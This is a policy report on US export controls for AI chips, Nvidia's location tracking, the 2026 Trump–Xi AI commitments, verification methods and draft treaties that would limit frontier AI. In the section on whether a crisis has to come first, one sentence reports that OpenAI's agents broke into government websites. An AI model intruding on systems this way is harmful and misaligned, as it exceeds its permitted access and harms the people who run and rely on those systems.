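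Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. A cluster of that size draws less than a megawatt, too little for satellites to spot reliably, so Washington has to rely on records. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't disclose this, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

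The checks also extend to the customers' customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers a firm from any country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts using them in a restricted way. The Bureau will consider licence applications case by case.

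Several law firms advising companies on the rule point out that it is unpredictable. The Bureau now says its 2023 controls already covered renting computing capacity to Chinese companies. Yet WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's earlier advice that providing such capacity was not subject to export rules, and questions whether the Bureau has the legal authority for the change. A data centre operator could have followed the published guidance and still be accused of a past violation.

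The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, roughly a tenth of the company's current sales. Nvidia expects no effect because other customers are waiting for the same chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Both could be right, since a supplier with more orders than it can fill loses little by turning some away. The same restriction would cost much more in a slump, so the present boom is a poor guide to what export controls cost the seller.

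### Making chips report their location

Licences are of little use if buyers can move the chips afterwards. Alvarez & Marsal cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Human inspectors have not solved the problem. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors while diverting about $510 million of equipment to China within weeks.

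Nvidia's answer is Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers. It reports the condition of each chip to Nvidia's cloud and can help show where the chip is. One way is to time messages between the chip and a computer in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 100*t* kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a computer there in less than 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner cannot reduce this minimum, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is inconclusive because the owner could have added delay.

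The method works only if the right chip is responding. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity for Nvidia's two newest generations, but not for the older one that includes the H100 and H200. The article also notes that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Location checks can help catch smugglers, but they could not enforce the rule on renting, let alone a limit on training.

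The program was voluntary at first, and Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline it. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. By the end of the month, Nvidia had made the program compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States and promised physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The program covered more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

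Congress may soon require some form of check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the text a House committee approved in March 2026, that mechanism could be location signals or merely "periodic" audits, as Rehman (2026) shows in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman objects that a cheat who can predict an audit can move the evidence first. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force manufacturers to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and that the government could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

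Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Of the two other bills attached to it, one would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would tighten limits on chip-making equipment.

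The industry's technical objections look weak. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, though it has since imposed a version of the tracking check on its own customers. Its commercial worry is easier to understand, given how Beijing reacted to the proposal alone.

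### Buyers in the Gulf, Asia and Europe

The best evidence that checks can open trade comes from the Gulf. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia built the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East with American chips, under a monitoring system based on the conditions of its export licence. The Abu Dhabi company G42 trains models in a computing environment that the American government has validated. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal presents both as proof that security conditions and fast deployment are compatible. It discloses its interest in that conclusion, since it oversees security at the university and its staff helped design G42's system. It also concedes that both projects had support from heads of state and individually negotiated licences, which most buyers could not expect.

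Washington has abandoned an attempt to give other buyers a standard way to obtain chips. A January 2025 rule divided countries into tiers but let approved data centres in the middle tier buy more chips if they met security conditions. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May. The November rule formally abolished it, including the scheme for approved data centres. Buyers willing to accept inspections now have no published standard that would guarantee them chips in return.

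The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, so a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence while an American competitor operating in Malaysia does not. Huawei is ready to serve customers frustrated by the rule. In April 2026 it extended its service for renting AI models to nine more countries, including four of the five that now need licences. It is unclear how many customers will switch, because the rule is only weeks old and Huawei's chips are still weaker.

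Joining a political alliance with the United States has not exempted states from these restrictions. In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a shared approach to protecting AI supply chains. The partners were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (VOA 2026). They promised to work together against theft and smuggling, and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. About a day later, the Bureau's rule required new licences for chips going to Singapore and, except for some approved buyers, the Emirates. It also excluded chip designers based in Israel from a category that would have made it easier for them to use foreign factories. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet.

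No member of the European Union signed the declaration, but European companies are still subject to American controls. The equipment bill before Congress would have Washington negotiate with its allies and then impose limits on their companies anyway. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. European data centres that want more American chips must also check their customers for Chinese ownership.

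These pressures strengthen the case for "sovereign" AI, meaning computing capacity that a country controls itself. Nvidia advertises its cloud partners as a way to get this capacity. But a data centre that uses Nvidia chips still depends on American export licences, and its operator may have to let an American company confirm where the chips are. "Sovereign" often means only that the building and the data stay in the country.

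### When the supplier's own government cuts off supply

Customers of AI models face the same risk as chip buyers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

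For a company that had built its work around those models, 19 days without them could do more harm than a privacy breach. Confidential computing would not have helped, because it can't guarantee that a model will stay available. A cautious customer would keep a second supplier or a downloaded model in reserve, and a cautious government might pay for a domestic one. The June order therefore gave foreign customers a reason to diversify even if they trusted Anthropic completely.

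### What would differ if the checks were mutual

Gulf buyers accepted American checks while China resisted them, probably because only the Gulf buyers stood to gain from them. The Saudi university keeps its licence and its supercomputer by showing that it follows the rules, and Saudi Arabia had no domestic chip industry to protect. Location checks help keep chips out of China by showing where they are, so China gains nothing when the checks work and has good reason to discredit them.

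A mutual agreement could give China something in return for passing inspections. Washington could guarantee a supply of chips as long as inspectors could confirm that the Chinese buyers stayed within an agreed limit on training, and American data centres could accept the same limit and inspectors. Engineers from both countries could examine the tracking equipment before anyone installed it, and a joint body could receive the readings instead of Nvidia. The agreement could also list the only grounds for suspending supplies and require notice beforehand. This would address the fear of a sudden cut-off, which inspecting the hardware cannot remove.

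Under an agreement on equal limits, Washington could no longer change the terms of its controls at will, as it has done repeatedly since 2025, and would have to open its own data centres to inspection. It would also have to give up trying to keep China behind, which is part of the aim of the present controls. Such an agreement makes sense only to a government that values its rival's restraint more than a lead over it.

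The immediate gain in trade from mutual checks might be modest. If distrust were the only reason H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, removing it could release about $16 billion worth of chips, equal to 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue for one quarter. The true figure would be lower because, even if checks could show China what is inside an American chip, Beijing would still want to protect Huawei and other Chinese chip makers.

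## US-China diplomacy and other governments: what states have accepted so far

The United States and China have no agreement of that kind. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and accepted much less: a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the United States, a shared position on human involvement in military decisions.

### Three summits in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May. AI does not appear in the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), or in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the main talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Five days after those talks, a Chinese spokesperson said the leaders had discussed AI and agreed to hold a dialogue on it between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue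 on AI* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower goal. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that he told CNBC in May the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Such a protocol would restrict third parties and require little of either government. The two sides also described the rest of the summit differently, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine, according to Liu (2026) in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

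In September, shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington, American officials proposed a dialogue and a way for each country to notify the other of AI-related security incidents, and the leaders accepted both. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the result the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China's official list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "AI Dialogue". The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

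The different names may not matter, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The missing details matter more. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

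Neither commitment appears in the Chinese state news agency's account, which Xiong (2026) reproduces in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. In that account, Xi calls for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with what Bessent described but much vaguer. The evidence is firmer for an older and narrower commitment. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the official Chinese summary echoed the American one, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

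| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No AI in the fact sheet; Bessent describes a protocol against misuse by terrorists | No AI in the account of the main talks; a spokesperson later confirms an AI dialogue |
| Washington, September | "SI Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents | "AI Dialogue", a channel for AI incidents and a planned military memorandum |
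| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" to follow | More coordination on AI risks; AI always under human control |

### What a channel can do without checks

None of these commitments includes a way to verify compliance. War on the Rocks (2026) therefore treats the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. They are voluntary, do not restrain either side's AI development, and leave the balance of power between the two countries unchanged. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the November position, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

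Such measures can still be useful, even for dangers their founders did not foresee. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments added centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

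But governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such arrangement, the Vienna Document. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself.

China's use of its existing military hotline with the United States is discouraging. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes the scholar Carla Freeman, who explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. After a cyberattack by an autonomous AI system, the targeted government might have only minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

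A government may not believe its rival even if the rival calls promptly. Suppose the government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival ordered an attack, and the rival says it was an accident. A guilty rival would say the same, so the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Now suppose the rival also sends a record of what its AI system did. An innocent government could always supply this record, but a guilty one could forge it only one time in ten, so the estimate should fall to about 2 percent.

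Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* describes tamper-evident records that show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Adding them to the incident channel would be a modest first use of verification and would not require either country to limit its AI. But records from a military system could reveal how that system works. A neutral data centre could in principle examine them and report only whether they supported a claim that the incident was an accident, but the two governments would have to build it before a crisis.

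The position on military decisions depends less on verification. Neither government wants a machine to start a major war, so neither has much to gain by breaking its word. The temptation to break it is greater in smaller engagements, where waiting for a human may mean losing the battle. Even when a human is involved, the computer may in effect make the decision, as when an officer spends only ten seconds approving its list of targets.

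Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" requires, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals. A common definition would help the two countries recognise a breach if evidence of one emerged, but it would not let them check whether the other was complying.

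### A joint paper on how to check

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published a paper by researchers from both sides. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could make more cooperation possible by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. They ask how to turn broad aims into checkable claims, and discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

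Pre-release testing shows how the approaches might complement one another. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The claim "We test our models responsibly" is too vague to verify, but "This developer ran this test on this model before releasing it" is specific enough. An auditor could provide oversight by watching the test. A signed cryptographic record could prove that the developer released the model that was tested, and instruments in the data centre could help show that it had not secretly trained a different model there.

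Each method also requires trusting somebody, whether the auditor, the maker of the chip that signs the record, or whoever installed the instruments. Shih and colleagues therefore consider how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. They note that some methods are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and talks with officials and industry.

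The paper is evidence that Chinese and Western experts can discuss verification in common terms, but it does not commit either government. Informal work like this has sometimes come before official policy, but the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has run for seven years, and the governments have adopted only the broadest ideas discussed there.

### What each side objects to

The main American objection is that a country in the lead has little reason to restrain itself. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year" and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that he was not looking to open American AI to China. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Bessent says American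 laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Chatham House adds that Washington does not need an international agreement to control American companies, because it can regulate them at home. Domestic regulation can address risks that American companies create, but it does not help with dangerous models from China, which worry Bessent, or with the pressure on American laboratories to move faster because Chinese ones might.

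Chinese officials object to safety rules that would also hold China back, and they have some reason to be suspicious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for developers to slow down if AI's abilities outrun its safeguards. But the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Amodei's proposal also includes blocking chip sales to China and other measures to preserve the American lead. When asked about the proposal in September, China's Foreign Ministry criticised "threat narratives" without taking a position on slowing down. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump discussed AI risks in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its chip controls. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules.

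Even a pause with identical rules for both countries would preserve the American lead, so Beijing might not regard it as equal. Trump, however, believes that China wants limits to stop American progress. A single agreement can hardly both preserve the American lead and give it up, so precise terms would answer at least one of these objections, although they might confirm the other.

China also objects to intrusive inspection. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Dong, in an article published by Tsinghua University's security centre, suggests cryptographic checks as a way to avoid that exposure. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, proposes that the parties choose a few narrow claims to check and keep everything else private.

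Neither China nor the United States gives even domestic inspectors much access to AI laboratories. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, but Zhao explains that Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. In the United States, such a role has only been proposed. Under an international agreement on training, both governments would therefore have to give a rival's inspectors more access than they now require laboratories to give domestic ones.

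The two bureaucracies are also poorly matched. China handles AI diplomacy through its Foreign Ministry's arms control department, while the United States divides it among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that at least eight Chinese bodies have a stake in the subject, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. The paper forecasts at least one to two years of work, leading to a set of overlapping technical and political arrangements rather than a single treaty.

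*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the talks for now to exchanging technical practices on matters such as cybersecurity, and leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. It also recommends that senior officials bring technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. A narrow agenda should make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also exclude chips, the most valuable thing Washington could offer China in return for accepting inspections.

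### Whether a crisis has to come first

Chatham House argues that serious governance of AI may emerge only after a crisis, when politicians stand to lose more by doing nothing than by cooperating. Rivalry between the United States and China is only one of the reasons it gives. International institutions also cannot enforce rules on powerful states, governments disagree about basic facts, and regulators know far less than the companies they oversee. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

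The Cold War partly supports this view. It suggests that fear may get leaders talking quickly without producing an agreement they can rely on. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they did not accept intrusive missile inspections until 1987, after the politics in Moscow had changed.

Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan because verification takes years to develop. Governments that suddenly wanted to limit training might settle for crude measures, such as switching off whole data centres, or for promises that neither side believed. A crisis could also lead to retaliation instead of a treaty, for example if an AI system damaged a power grid and each government blamed the other.

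A catastrophe may not be necessary. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Eight weeks later he announced joint guardrails. By then American voters had turned against data centres, a series of technology outages had put pressure on the White House, and OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites. Nobody can show which of these events, if any, changed his mind, but they were much less severe than the kind of crisis that produced the hotline.

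### The United Nations and other governments

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief published by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board in June 2025, groups the possible verification methods into institutional audits, software records, hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers. According to the brief, the EU, the United States and China already require or encourage some self-reporting by developers, but this is no substitute for outside verification.

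The board thinks inspectors could soon verify how much compute a developer uses, where its data centres are, where its training data came from and whether it followed safety procedures, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. It is less hopeful about verifying what a model can do by examining its inner workings, because researchers do not understand them well enough. It favours starting with compute and adding checks inside the hardware later, which is close to what Harack and colleagues propose. It also discusses jointly operated data centres as a way to protect secrets. The brief gives smaller countries a common technical starting point, but independent scientists wrote it and it does not represent the UN's official position.

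The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Chatham House expects little from them, because the UN cannot overrule its members on technology and tends to weaken its texts until everyone can agree. The EU has a law on AI, but pressure from companies, fear of American retaliation and worries about growth have shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness. Britain promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

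China has courted the countries that feel left out. In 2025 Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, that would write rules and make AI a public good for all countries (Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*). Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These partnerships offer access and influence, but they won't necessarily include any checks on Chinese AI.

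Many developing countries want chips, data and computing power more than new restrictions, according to Chatham House, and middle powers worry that strict governance would cut off their access to the best technology. This generalises about well over a hundred countries, but it fits their interests. An agreement that offered them only inspections would have little appeal, but many might join if it guaranteed a supply of chips to buyers who accepted inspections. American policy is moving away from such an offer. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, verification might become simpler, because fewer countries would host large American data centres, but Washington would have less to offer other countries.

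### Is the obstacle technology or will?

The simple race used earlier to explain bargaining can help separate a lack of verification from a lack of will. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, and holding back while its rival races is worth 0. Ignoring its own temptation to cheat, the government will accept a limit if

3*q* ≥ *P*,

where *q* is the chance that its rival will comply and *P* is the value of an open race. If an open race is worth 1, the government needs to be only one-third sure of its rival. If the race is worth 2, it needs to be two-thirds sure, and verification could easily decide the matter. If it expects to win and values the race at 4, even certainty is not enough.

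Trump's statements put the United States in the last group. He said that America was ahead and intended to stay there, not that he would accept limits if he could trust China to keep them. Lack of will in Washington therefore seems to be the main obstacle to limits on frontier development at present. It is harder to judge what Beijing would accept, because Washington has not publicly offered it equal limits with equal inspections.

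What leaders want may depend on what they think is possible. Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* argues that people see an arms race as inevitable largely because they lack robust ways to verify restraint. But it reports that there is no consensus on how much a proven, ready system would change leaders' decisions. Harack and colleagues find that existing hardware could verify some agreements, which makes it possible to look for evidence on this question.

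| What to watch | If verification is the main obstacle | If will is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements that existing methods can check | Governments sign them | Governments leave them unsigned |
| Public spending on verification research | It grows quickly | It stays small |
| A successful trial between American and Chinese laboratories | Official positions change | Official positions stay the same |
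| A smaller American lead | Washington's position changes little | Washington becomes more interested in limits |

The evidence so far suggests that what states accept depends mostly on political will. Neither government's account of the summits mentions a joint test of a model before release, although the trial with Google DeepMind's Gemini suggests how a small one could work. Known grants for verification research amount to millions of dollars, while the AI industry spends hundreds of billions, though intelligence agencies may be spending more on this research in secret. Trump also shifted towards guardrails without any comparable change in what inspectors could do.

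The incident channel is the easiest of these agreements to test because it needs almost no verification to start. The two governments only need to choose a contact on each side, agree on what counts as an incident, and answer when the other calls. If the channel is not working a year after they announced it, immature technology will not be a good explanation for the delay.

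## Proposed regimes, scenarios and expert forecasts: who would gain and lose power

Governments that wanted to limit AI would still have to agree on which limit to set, and the choice would help determine how powerful each of them became. Some of the terms researchers have drafted would let weaker states catch up with the United States, while others would let it pull further ahead.

### What leaders and followers would want

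Aarne and Petrie describe two promises that a state leading in AI could make to its rivals. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any major state from getting too far ahead of the others in AI. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead as long as its AI did not threaten other states' security, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

Leaders would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, which would let them keep most of the benefits of AI. Followers have reason to hold out for a balance of power early, while their armies and economies still give them leverage. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, shows why in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If AI let one economy grow by 150 percent a year and an equal rival by 100 percent, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years. With growth of 5 and 3 percent, it would be only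 21 percent larger. The follower's case for acting early is much stronger if AI speeds up growth enormously.

Aarne and Petrie list seven ways to keep a balance of power.

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cap the size of models, data sets or training runs | Better algorithms could still widen a lead |
| Cap each state's total AI compute | Some states would still use their compute more efficiently |
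| Cap what models can do | Tests must withstand deliberate cheating, and a state with more chips could still use its models more widely |
| Share access to leading models | Automatic enforcement would probably need a trusted third party |
| Give each bloc a veto | A veto limited to frontier training runs would be hard to build |
| Develop frontier AI in one joint project | States would have to make a large political concession |
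| Cap the size of armed forces | AI might bring military advantages without new weapons |

Sharing models would give followers the most immediate help. With secure chips, a leader could send a model to a rival's data centre. The rival could use the model privately but not copy it, and the leader could not take it back. The leader might still charge a market price, and the rival would still depend on the leader for improvements because it would not learn how to build the next model.

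Under a veto, each bloc might be able to disable much of the other's AI compute, which would instead give bargaining power to states that lag in AI. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often, but a lagging state could demand a slowdown or a share of the technology in return for not using it.

A sovereignty guarantee is harder to verify than most of these measures. States could agree not to build particular weapons that weaken nuclear deterrence, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences in 1972. But AI might lead to weapons nobody has thought of, and ruling those out would require monitoring a country's whole research system. By the time such a weapon appeared, the follower might be too weak to insist on new terms. The guarantee would also do little for a country such as Indonesia, which has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector,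 unless the leader also gave up powerful non-nuclear weapons.

### A halt governed by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is closer to a balance-of-power guarantee. It would stop progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

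The treaty would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models from 2025, each used four to five times the upper limit. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the upper limit in about a month, and ten would reach the lower limit in the same time. The rules would therefore apply to universities and small companies. Satellites can reliably spot only data centres about ten times larger than the 1,000-chip cluster, so enforcement would depend on knowing where chips had gone.

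The treaty would also ban research that moved AI towards superintelligence or made compliance harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, and this would intrude on scientists more than a limit on chips would.

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing Executive Council. Other states with significant power over AI might join later, but the council would be kept small so that it could change the rules quickly. Countries outside the council could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join the agreement might face sanctions and visa bans and lose access to chips, and members would disrupt any attempt to build superintelligence.

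The proposal accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead. It lists other drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information, and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

The United States would keep its lead at first. American companies could go on using existing models, and the country would start with far more hardware than any other. In May 2025, almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But the United States could no longer use that hardware to improve its models faster than its rivals improved theirs, so China would stop falling further behind, though it would not have caught up.

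China might reject such a freeze. A commenter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks Beijing would accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz replies that even a wise and cooperative American government could not concede equality without getting a lot in return.

### Plan A: letting others catch up

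Plan A would allow much more AI development than the draft treaty. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the United States and China would first declare their data centres, and the whole world would pause training during negotiations. Developers would then resume training under "total research transparency", which would require them to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though they would keep the weights private.

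In the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI's capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause, with AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on making superintelligence safe. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who present an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, report that the pause could continue indefinitely if the safety problem remained unsolved.

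| Term | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI | No new training above 10^24 calculations | A shared ceiling that rises to the level of top human experts, then a pause |
| Research | Ban on work that leads towards superintelligence | Developers publish their methods |
| Who decides | A council that starts with the United States and China | National regulators, with disputes between states left to bargaining |
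| What other states get | Security and access to AI infrastructure | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates |
| Response to a serious breach | Sanctions and disruption of the forbidden project | Destruction of data centres built since the deal |

Plan A would deliberately shrink the American lead. Kokotajlo expects slower, open research to let other companies and countries reach the frontier, which he thinks is safer than leaving a few executives or one president in control. This would be a greater concession for the United States than a cap on training, because if the deal collapsed, Washington could not take back what rivals had learned.

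China's main reason to agree to a deal is that an enforced tie is better than losing. But *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that Beijing expects to lose. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal and the United States would have more. A deal would therefore require both governments to fear the race at the same time.

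Under Plan A, countries would also cap economic growth at one doubling a year by trading permits for compute. Equal growth rates would prevent the ninefold gap in Alexander's example, but they would also keep small economies small relative to large ones. Much would depend on how states divided the permits. A poor country could sell any permits it couldn't use, so a generous allocation would transfer wealth to it without requiring it to build any AI.

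The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is about 5 percent of the total and more than three times the 1.5 percent in the AI Futures Project's estimate. Governments with inspectors and customer records might account for more chips than researchers working from public information.

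### Who would control the checks

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that a state at the centre of a network can exploit the countries that depend on that network, either by watching what passes through it or by cutting them off. A state could watch its rivals by secretly controlling a supposedly neutral data centre, or shut them out by controlling the licences for AI chips.

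The United States already has some of this power through its chip exports. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the January 2025 rule, since abolished, controlled where buyers could install their chips. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues that Washington uses data centres and access to compute to project power in the Gulf. A joint verification system could limit this power by putting it under shared rules, or extend it by giving American controls an international mandate.

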